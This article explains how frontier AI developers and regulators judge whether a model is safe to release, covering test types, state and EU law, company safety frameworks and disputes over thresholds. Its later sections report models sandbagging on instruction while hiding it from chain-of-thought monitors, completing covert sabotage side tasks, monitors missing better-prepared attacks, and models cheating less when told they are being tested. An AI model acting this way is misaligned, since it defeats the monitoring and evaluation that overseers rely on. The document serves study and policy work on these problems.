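# Deployment Risk Assessments for Frontier AI: How Developers and Outsiders Judge Whether a Model Is Safe to Release

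## What is a deployment risk assessment?

A deployment risk assessment is a documented judgement of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model is safe to put into use and, if so, what safeguards it needs. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models make these assessments before a release. The European Union and California now require parts of the assessment by law, and laws in New York and Illinois start to apply in January 2027. The judgement draws on tests of the model and on the plan for offering it, including who may use it, what it can access, and how closely it will be monitored.

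Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable that exist. A single model can draft a contract, debug a program or plan an experiment. These abilities form during training, when a computer adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) to fit an enormous body of data. Developers don't program each ability individually, and they often learn what a model can do only by trying it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) loosely defines a frontier model as one whose capabilities are close to or exceed the average of the best existing models, and which also differs from other models in scale, design or the resulting mix of abilities. Both conditions matter for safety because a more capable model succeeds at more tasks, including harmful ones, and researchers understand a novel model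 less well.

### Forms of deployment

Deployment means making a model available for use. The narrowest form is internal use by the company's own researchers and engineers, for instance to write code. A developer may also give access to selected partners under contract. A public product, such as a chat assistant, lets anyone who signs up use the model through an interface the developer designed. An application programming interface (API) lets other companies build applications that send requests to the model. In all of these cases the weights stay on servers under the developer's control, so the developer can monitor use, filter it or switch it off. In an open-weight release, the developer gives up that control by publishing the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it and pass it on.

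The choice among these forms only partly determines who can use a model. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, the decision to make a component available and to whom, from access, the practical conditions of using it. A model with published weights may be out of reach for a researcher who cannot afford the computers to run it. Making a model easy to use widens its reach under any form of release.

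### The 2023 proposal

Shevlane and his twenty co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. They focused on extreme harm, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order. They left out harm from models that do important work badly and harm that depends mostly on wider social and economic forces, because the new tests they had in mind would reveal less about either.

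Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to run two kinds of test. One is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which measures whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. They listed nine abilities to look for: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation. A model capable of self-proliferation could break out of its local environment, earn money and buy computing power to run further AI systems. The evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release.

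An alignment evaluation measures whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully or against instructions. Testers check whether the model pursues goals nobody gave it, seeks power, resists being shut down or can be drawn into collusion with other AI systems. They also check whether it holds out against malicious users who want its dangerous abilities. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) predicted that these tests would be harder to build than tests of dangerous capabilities. If a model says in a test that it doesn't object to being shut down, that is weak evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown.

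A rule of thumb combines the two results. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own tendencies are bad. To deploy such a model, a developer needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence from alignment evaluations that it will behave as intended.

The workflow around these tests begins before the model exists. The developer studies earlier and smaller models, forecasts what the planned one will be able to do and decides whether to train it. Researchers repeat the tests during training, and alarming results are grounds for a pause. Before release, test results come from the developer's own staff, who know the design and have the deepest access, from outside researchers, and from independent auditors who give a verdict on safety. These results feed the deployment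 risk assessment, which has two questions to answer:

1. Is the model safe to deploy?
2. Which guardrails would keep the deployment safe?

If the results are worrying, the developer can hold the model back or change the plan, for example by admitting fewer users or removing tools. But Shevlane and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable and poorly aligned model could pose extreme risk even in a small, restricted deployment. If the developer goes ahead, it widens access gradually as evidence of safety accumulates, keeps monitoring, tests again after significant updates, and stays ready to restrict or end the deployment. Shevlane and colleagues also suggested that developers share the assessment before release with auditors, researchers, regulators or the public, and that some internal deployments might need an evaluation too. They presented all this as an ambitious blueprint and conceded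 that the supply of outside auditors it relied on was still underdeveloped.

### Why a test result is not yet a risk assessment

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. An evaluation result shows what a model did under test conditions, which isn't enough on its own to determine either one. The probability of harm depends on who gets the model and what they can do with it.

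Suppose a model finds serious security flaws in 40 out of 100 test programs, and its developer is considering two release plans. Under the first, 300 security engineers at partner companies can use the model to read and comment on code, but it cannot run anything, and staff review the logs. Under the second, 30 million users can access the model through an API. It can run code, browse the web, and work unsupervised for hours, with only a light automatic filter on its outputs. The model's test score is the same under both plans. But if one user in 100,000 would attack somebody's systems given the means, the first plan includes an average of 0.003 would-be attackers, before accounting for partner vetting, and the second includes 300. An attacker among the engineers would also have to carry out every step by hand while staff reviewed the logs, whereas an API customer could have the model do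 much of the work.

What connects the score to a risk is a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a given harm could come about and through whom. It shows which steps the model makes easier, which still need money, materials or skill from elsewhere, and where a safeguard could break the chain. (Developers' own rules add capability thresholds, levels of ability fixed in advance at which stronger safeguards become due.)

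A reassuring score needs the same caution, because tools can add to what a model can do and a test of the model alone may understate the capabilities users will have. Shevlane and colleagues therefore recommended testing models both with and without the tools, filters and other components around them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary rulebook for complying with the AI Act, similarly calls on developers to consider the system architecture, other software that may incorporate the model, and the computing power available while it runs.

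### The eight deployment variables

An appendix to the 2023 paper lists eight features of a deployment that a developer can adjust in response to test results. The table below sets them beside the closest entries in the Code of Practice, though the matches are approximate. The Code entries are taken from an appendix to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the part of the Code that deals with severe risks.

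| Deployment variable | What it covers | Nearest risk source in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Number of users, of agents running at once, of calls per day, of applications built on the model | Scalability; number of business users and end-users |
| Use restrictions | Whether the developer prohibits certain high-stakes applications | Inappropriate use of the model |
| Generality | One model for many applications, or narrower versions fine-tuned (trained further) for each | No direct counterpart |
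| Autonomy | Whether the system answers queries or carries out tasks, how long its chains of actions run, whether it can define new types of action | Level of human oversight, including degree of model autonomy |
| Tool use | Web browsing, telephone calls, running code, robotic hardware, APIs, lasting memory | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems |
| Depth of model access | How restricted the interaction is, whether users can reach all the model's capabilities, whether they can fine-tune it | Release and distribution strategies; vulnerability to removal of guardrails |
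| Oversight and moderation | How closely the provider monitors outputs, and whether it filters some automatically | Level of human oversight |
| Global planning | Whether the model sees many users' interactions at once and can plan across them, or deals with each user separately | No direct counterpart |

The ninth row of the paper's table covers changes to the model itself, such as deploying a smaller version or trying to remove a dangerous capability through fine-tuning. The other eight rows cover changes to the conditions around the model.

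The two lists overlap heavily on scale, autonomy, tools and access. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* also overlaps with them, tying risk to a model's reach, autonomy, access to tools, release strategy and the potential to remove guardrails. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, also helped draft the Code's safety chapter as a chair and a vice-chair.

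The two lists serve different purposes, though. Shevlane and colleagues listed things a developer can adjust. The Code lists sources of risk for developers to look for, and several of those are partly or wholly outside a developer's control, such as the balance between attack and defence in a given field, the number and motivation of malicious actors, and the vulnerability of the environment that the model affects. It also includes weak security and theft of the model, which the 2023 paper treats separately from the deployment variables. The most notable omission from the Code is global planning. The closest item in the Code, interaction with other AI systems, concerns several systems acting on one another, while Shevlane and colleagues had in mind one model with a view across many conversations.

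Both documents list variables for an assessor to ask about, but neither estimates how much any single variable changes the risk. Those estimates have to come from evidence about particular models and uses.

### Whom the law covers, and from when

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models only to those "with systemic risk". It presumes a model has this status if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of such models. In their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules, and warned that hundreds of models could pass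 the threshold within a few years. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the Act binds them either way. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them in August 2026 for new models, and gains it in August 2027 for models already on the market.

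California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets a threshold ten times higher, at more than 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A company that uses a model only in-house has therefore not deployed it under this definition, although other provisions of the law do cover internal use.

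New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) uses the same two thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how amendments brought it close to the Californian text. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is largely modelled on the two earlier laws. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the provisions on safety frameworks and independent audits take effect a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

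Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, since frontier developers operate in all three states. The federal government has been hostile to such state rules. President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", but AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported that, as of June 2026, the White House had given no sign of suing a state.

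At the centre of SB 53 stands the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that the way a company builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property losses of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

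- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

California's threshold of fifty casualties is far lower than the tens of thousands of deaths in the 2023 paper, but its definition is narrower in other respects. It does not cover political disruption, whereas the EU Code requires developers to examine harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition also leaves out damage that builds up through many small harms to many users. The statute excludes risks from information that anyone can find in substantially similar form outside an AI model,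 so a model that only repeats the contents of a dangerous published manual creates no catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

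## How does a developer get from test results to a release decision?

The laws described above leave the hardest part of the judgement to the companies. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, a set of rules linking capability thresholds to safeguards and release decisions, but the developer chooses what goes into it. Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) had sketched the basic idea in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed standard protocols under which a model's assessed risk would determine whether it could be released without restriction, released with safeguards, or not released at all. They expected many cases to call for release with safeguards.

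### From threat models to a recorded decision

Other industries already have a standard order for such decisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) draws on international standards to set out five stages. In the planning stage, an organisation sets its safety goals and decides how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how severe each harm would be, and evaluates the results against the criteria it set during planning. Finally, it reduces the risk until it is acceptable. The order matters because a company that sets its criteria after seeing the results can choose criteria that those results already meet.

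Frontier developers go through roughly these stages, but Ziosi and colleagues conclude that developers' practices often fit poorly with the established standards and may even undermine them. Part of the problem is that the standards written for AI mostly address systems built for one purpose, whereas nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a general-purpose model.

A developer starts with threat models. One worried about cyberattacks has to consider separately a lone criminal who cannot write working attack code and a state team that can but wants to work faster, because the same model could greatly improve the criminal's chances of success and barely change the team's. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. This is a serious gap, because developers do not set tests or thresholds for threats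 they have not listed.

Testers then try to find out how far the model can get on the steps that matter, a process called elicitation. They vary the prompts, add tools and software around the model, and let it work for longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats its results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because more prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out behaviour that the testers never saw.

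Comparing those results with a threshold involves several choices. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, uses two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model counts as High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It counts as Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. No test directly measures "meaningful help to a novice", so OpenAI tested whether Astra could troubleshoot laboratory work, reasoning that practical laboratory skill is one of the main things novices lack. It based its pass marks, which it calls indicative thresholds, on the performance of human experts. The table gives the results for three of the four tests.

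| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how, 60 questions | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |

Astra also passed the fourth test, shown in the last row, which made three passes out of four. This pass depended on the scoring rule. Astra's score of 63.33% amounts to 38 correct answers out of 60, well short of the threshold. But OpenAI trains its models to refuse some questions that could help with weapons, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. OpenAI therefore counted the refusals and partial answers, equivalent to 16 more questions, as correct. The resulting score is an upper bound, since Astra might have got some of those questions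 wrong. OpenAI decided to treat the model as High as a precaution, and added that laboratory studies with real people might change that conclusion. It also acknowledged that two of the tests Astra passed may have become too easy to reveal differences between models.

For the Critical level, OpenAI dropped two of its three earlier tests and added three new ones. Astra passed none of the resulting four tests. OpenAI itself chose the tests, set the pass marks and decided how to combine the results.

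When a model reaches a threshold, the developer also tests the safeguards, usually by having people and automated systems try to get past them. It then has to estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. In the earlier example, a model has 30 million users, of whom 300 would attack somebody's systems given the means. If the safeguards stop 95% of those people, 15 get through. But the 300 came from an assumption that one user in 100,000 is a would-be attacker. If the real share is ten times higher, 150 get through, and testing the model would not reveal this. The developer also needs to know how much damage each attacker could do and decide how much expected damage is too much.

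### How developers argue about the remaining risk

Since most of those quantities are unknown, developers tend to argue for a low residual risk in words. Anthropic lays out its reasoning as numbered claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. One part deals with the danger that a model has harmful tendencies of its own, known as misalignment. Anthropic claims that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and still undetected, is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It offers four grounds for this:

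- its experience with earlier models;
- its experience with training processes deliberately designed to be adversarial;
- the particular way it trained the models in question;
- its assessment of how those models behave.

Each of these grounds alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several modest pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. For example, if models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested, that would undermine both the assessment of current models and some of the experience with earlier ones. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument.

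Anthropic also makes claims in the report about what would happen if the first ones were wrong. It considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model had pervasive, undetected misalignment. The case for low risk therefore depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is absent. Readers can at least see this from how Anthropic sets out the argument, and can decide which claim to challenge.

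Besides approving or rejecting a release, a developer can offer the same model with different safeguards to different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has more permissive safeguards. A developer can also change the restrictions between versions. In Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept most of the restrictions of Fable 5 but began to allow some searching for software vulnerabilities.

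Finally, the developer records its reasons. Companies usually publish a system card with each major model that describes its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's risk reports cover several models together. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Companies that have signed the EU Code give the AI Office a more detailed report.

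### Who decides and who can object

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and recommends a course of action. The company's leadership then decides. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must accept the safety argument before a model that has reached a threshold becomes generally available.

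All three arrangements let specialists object, but the executives who can overrule them also answer for the company's revenue. To counter this, the EU Code asks companies to separate the people responsible for a risk from those who oversee and challenge them. Anthropic's policy gave staff an anonymous channel for reporting suspected breaches of the company's own rules, and SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic risks. None of the three companies' rules gives an outsider the power to stop a release.

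### What the three frameworks require

The frameworks differ most in how firmly they tie a threshold to a consequence.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Preparedness Framework (April 2025; applied to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026) | Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) |
| What triggers stronger safeguards | Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research | High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, with earlier alert thresholds |
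| What blocks release | No automatic bar; Anthropic argues in risk reports that the risk is acceptable | Safeguards that do not "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A safety argument that the governance body does not accept |
| If rivals do not hold back | An appendix of commitments related to competitors | OpenAI may lower its requirements, under conditions | Google DeepMind may make its measures depend on adoption across the field |

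Anthropic used to have the strictest written framework. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause if it could not meet them. Version 3.0 ended that arrangement in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had replaced its pledge to stop training with more flexible responses. One executive's reason was that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Version 3.0 kept a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the measures Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from the company's own plans, and has an appendix on competitors.

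OpenAI had already written a similar exception into its framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's version is looser. The company says its measures fully protect the public only if other developers take similar ones, and that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do.

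The argument for these clauses is reasonable. If criminals can already use a rival's unguarded model, they will switch to it, so one company's restraint prevents little harm and loses it customers. The argument is weaker when the new model is better, cheaper or easier to reach than the existing one, because such a model adds attackers or makes existing ones more effective. Companies could also relax their rules in succession, with one citing a second and a third then citing both. OpenAI's conditions guard against the weaker uses of the argument, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

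Critics of Anthropic's change accepted that the company was being candid but objected to the change itself. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on arguments that it considered reasonable. He still preferred an open retreat to a silent breach later or a quiet rewrite just before a release. Others pointed out that if the pledge had always depended on rivals, Anthropic could have written it that way from the start.

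### Zones and acceptance criteria

In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety consultancy, published a framework with a simpler scheme based on two kinds of threshold. Red lines mark intolerable levels of risk, and yellow lines give early warning that a model is approaching them. If a model is below the yellow lines (the green zone), the developer can deploy it routinely and keep monitoring it. A model between the yellow and red lines (the yellow zone) calls for stronger safeguards and a controlled deployment. If a model crosses a red line (the red zone), the developer suspends deployment, development or both. When Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed recent models in July 2025, it placed all of them in the green and yellow zones. Unlike Anthropic's current policy, the scheme attaches a fixed consequence to the highest risk level, but someone still has to decide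 which zone a model falls in.

The EU Code focuses more on the reasoning between the test and the decision. A company that signs it first identifies the severe risks its model could pose. It must always examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company analyses each risk using model tests, information from outside the model and threat models, and estimates its probability and severity. It then compares these estimates with acceptance criteria it wrote beforehand. The criteria must include measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the model has not yet reached.

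The Code also requires a safety margin in case a company's tests missed something, the model gains abilities after the assessment, or safeguards work less well than expected. The company may go ahead only if it finds both each individual risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then repeat the risk identification and analysis. Here too, the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must justify them to a regulator that can question them.

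### GPT-6 Astra and cyberattacks

OpenAI's handling of the cyber threat from GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, shows how these steps fit together. Astra might help a malicious user find and exploit security flaws or, if misaligned, attack systems without permission. OpenAI defines a model's cyber capability as Critical if the model can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal.

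OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. While it was still testing Astra, it reported that it could not rule out Critical, and it strengthened its protections before it was certain. It later determined that Astra had reached that level. Words such as "many" and "well-defended" leave room for argument, and in this case OpenAI chose the higher rating.

Once a model reaches a threshold, the developer still has to decide which safeguards are enough. OpenAI's April 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for a Critical model, and OpenAI committed to halting further development at that level until it had specified them. It worked them out when it already had Astra. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, tightened access to them, and paused noncompliant internal work until it met the new controls.

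For the public release, OpenAI planned to restrict access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. It trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, and to refuse a wider range of requests from users it had flagged as potentially high-risk. Automated monitors check for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools. OpenAI tested the model's resistance to manipulation partly with automated attackers that it had kept out of training, to see whether that resistance extended beyond familiar attacks.

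In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reviewed an earlier incident involving the exploitation of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident did not involve Astra, but it had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's controls on training and testing. From retrospective tests, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, and OpenAI has since strengthened them.

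OpenAI said it released Astra because the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". What counts as sufficient is a judgement, and it has to take account of weaknesses that OpenAI's own tests found. Part of the monitoring relies on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases. The monitor had caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect such behaviour if Astra attempted it.

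Other results were more reassuring. A monitor that could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught every attack on a decoy target. Astra had hidden its reasoning mostly in tests where OpenAI pushed it to do so, and in ordinary alignment tests it stayed within its limits better than its predecessor did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute ran out of time to finish the tests closest to real working conditions.

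OpenAI released a model that could evade some of its monitors because it believed the model would seldom try. The tests support this belief but do not prove it. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Deliberate underperformance matters less for the cyber rating, which was already the highest OpenAI assigns, than for categories where a low score led to a lower rating, such as AI self-improvement, in which OpenAI placed Astra below High.

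### The dispute over thresholds

Critics of this system most often object that the thresholds are vague, and that the company selling the model both sets them and decides whether the model has crossed them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls Anthropic's marginal judgements "a function of vibes". The company collects a great deal of data, and the numbers rise with each model, but the company decides whether they have risen far enough to cross a threshold.

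Mowshowitz's main example is biology. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave teams of experts demanding research tasks, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Thirteen of the 16 participants in that task reported that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the company's earlier Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model misjudged which ideas were new. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks most such decisions turn out well, but he objects that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have led to a different decision.

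Mowshowitz disputes a second decision more directly. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic concluded that its threshold for this kind of risk had not been crossed, and Mowshowitz thinks it had. They largely disagree about what the threshold means, and a more precise definition would have settled that in advance.

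Anthropic has been open about how close some of these judgements are. When it released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described one as "much less clear" than for previous models, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Between that spring and August, it also revised its thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Better knowledge can justify revising a threshold, but when the company that benefits from a release also rewrites the standard for it, outsiders have trouble telling whether the change is an improvement or just convenient for the company. State law may add to the problem, because California can now penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, which makes a precise promise legally riskier than a vague one.

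Developers reply that the vagueness reflects the state of the science. When a model is near a threshold, tests can fail to establish whether it has crossed it, and a strict rule would then either block useful models for no good reason or give false comfort. Anthropic (2026) presented its new policy as an attempt to keep what had worked over two years and to make its decisions more transparent and itself more accountable for them. The current version includes rules for publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them. OpenAI can point to Astra, which it rated High in biology as a precaution and Critical in cybersecurity, although both ratings put the company at some disadvantage.

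That reply explains why a company may be unable to say how much added risk a given test score indicates, but not why it couldn't commit, before running a test, to the result that would change its decision. Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems into three groups: those that await scientific or technical consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where everyone agrees on the right practice but companies carry it out badly. The link between a score on a laboratory quiz and the risk of a real weapon belongs to the first group and may take years of research to establish. Setting a threshold before seeing the score is ordinary practice in other industries, and a developer could do it for its next model.

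## How far can tests before release be trusted?

Tests can mislead in either direction, but the worst error for a release decision is finding no problem in a dangerous model. Harmful behaviour in a test shows that a model is capable of it, but a model that does nothing harmful may or may not be safe. The testers may have tried too little, run out of time or looked in the wrong place, or the model may have recognised the test and changed its behaviour.

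Shevlane and colleagues listed most of these problems in 2023, alongside their own proposal for testing. Risk depends partly on things outside the model, such as how resilient society is and which later AI systems the model can use as tools. Nobody can foresee every route to a severe harm. A model may have undiscovered abilities, or behave well only when it detects signs of testing. Some abilities appear only in larger models, so forecasts based on smaller ones can miss them. Outside auditors were scarce. The last problem was overtrust, the danger that good test results give a developer false confidence and lead it to release a risky model. Developers and outside testers can now measure several of these problems.

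### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

A failed attempt in a capability test shows only that the model failed with that prompt, those tools and that much time. Shevlane and colleagues gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did significantly better on some problems when prompted to reason step by step. The model had not changed, so an assessment made at its launch would have understated what it could do.

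The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how large such a gap can be in November 2026. It tested a safeguard, but the same logic applies. The safeguard, now retired, was an automated monitor that used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to watch another AI agent for sabotage. The researchers gave the agent routine cloud-computing jobs, each with a secret harmful task attached, and varied only how well they prepared the attacks. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the monitor missed between 0.2% and 0.5% of successful harmful actions in the standard version of the test, and up to 23% when the attacks were better prepared. A developer who had run only the standard version would have recorded the safeguard as nearly perfect.

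Uneven effort can also distort comparisons between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, describes a test in which the model does an ordinary job on a real computer while trying to complete a harmful side task unnoticed. In one setting, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about 22% of attempts, more than any model Anthropic had released before. Much of that success came from an automated search for more effective instructions, which improved the results of almost every model but helped Mythos 5.1 the most. For a fairer comparison, Anthropic ran an equivalent search for the older Mythos Preview, against the monitor it had used at the time, and found a success rate of 15%.

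Testers can reduce this problem by trying as hard as a determined attacker would, such as by searching for better prompts automatically or training the model further on the task. They can also test a version that has not learned to refuse, as Anthropic did for some of its weapons tests. This avoids having to guess how the model would have answered, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra by counting refusals as correct answers. But testers can't try techniques that nobody has invented yet, so their results remain a lower bound on what the model can do. That is a good reason for the safety margin that the EU Code requires.

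When developers keep their best testing techniques private, outside readers can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that the testers made too little effort to draw it out. Developers have a legitimate reason for this secrecy. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a clever way of drawing out a dangerous ability could help a malicious user do the same with a similar model.

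### Models that recognise a test

Models often recognise a test and treat it as one, even when nothing in their answers shows it. To detect this, Anthropic now has an AI investigator review each transcript with tools that translate the model's internal activity into words. A judge model then scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the investigator found a link between recognising the test and a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, compares the share of transcripts scoring 6 or more. It was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, which came out in November 2026.

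For example, an early version of Mythos 5.1 took part in a simulated conversation spread over many months, in which a user became heavily dependent on it. The model declined to make major life decisions for the user and kept encouraging them to turn to friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned a test, but at several points the output of tools for reading the model's internal activity described the exchange as a graded exercise. Much later, the model briefly considered in its visible reasoning whether the scenario was a role-play. The model behaved well, but because it may have suspected a test, its behavior is weaker evidence of how it would treat a real person in distress.

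Training may encourage this habit. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grading system rewards good results. Anthropic found that early in this stage of Mythos 5.1's training, the model reasoned about a grader in most of the longer coding exercises, even though the prompts had not mentioned one. By the end of training, it did so in about 5% of exercises related to alignment.

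Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. In some cases Mythos 5.1 internally treated a scenario as fake and designed to test whether it would refuse a request, but complied anyway. The percentages above therefore don't show whether test results look too good or too bad. This is cheema's main criticism of the Mythos 5.2 system card: Anthropic reports how often the model recognises a test, but offers little or no estimate of how that changes its behaviour.

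To measure the effect, researchers have to change how strongly the model believes it is in a test and compare the results. They can inhibit the internal signals associated with that belief, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A simpler method is to tell the model it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts a model to cheat and added one sentence to the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and in 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

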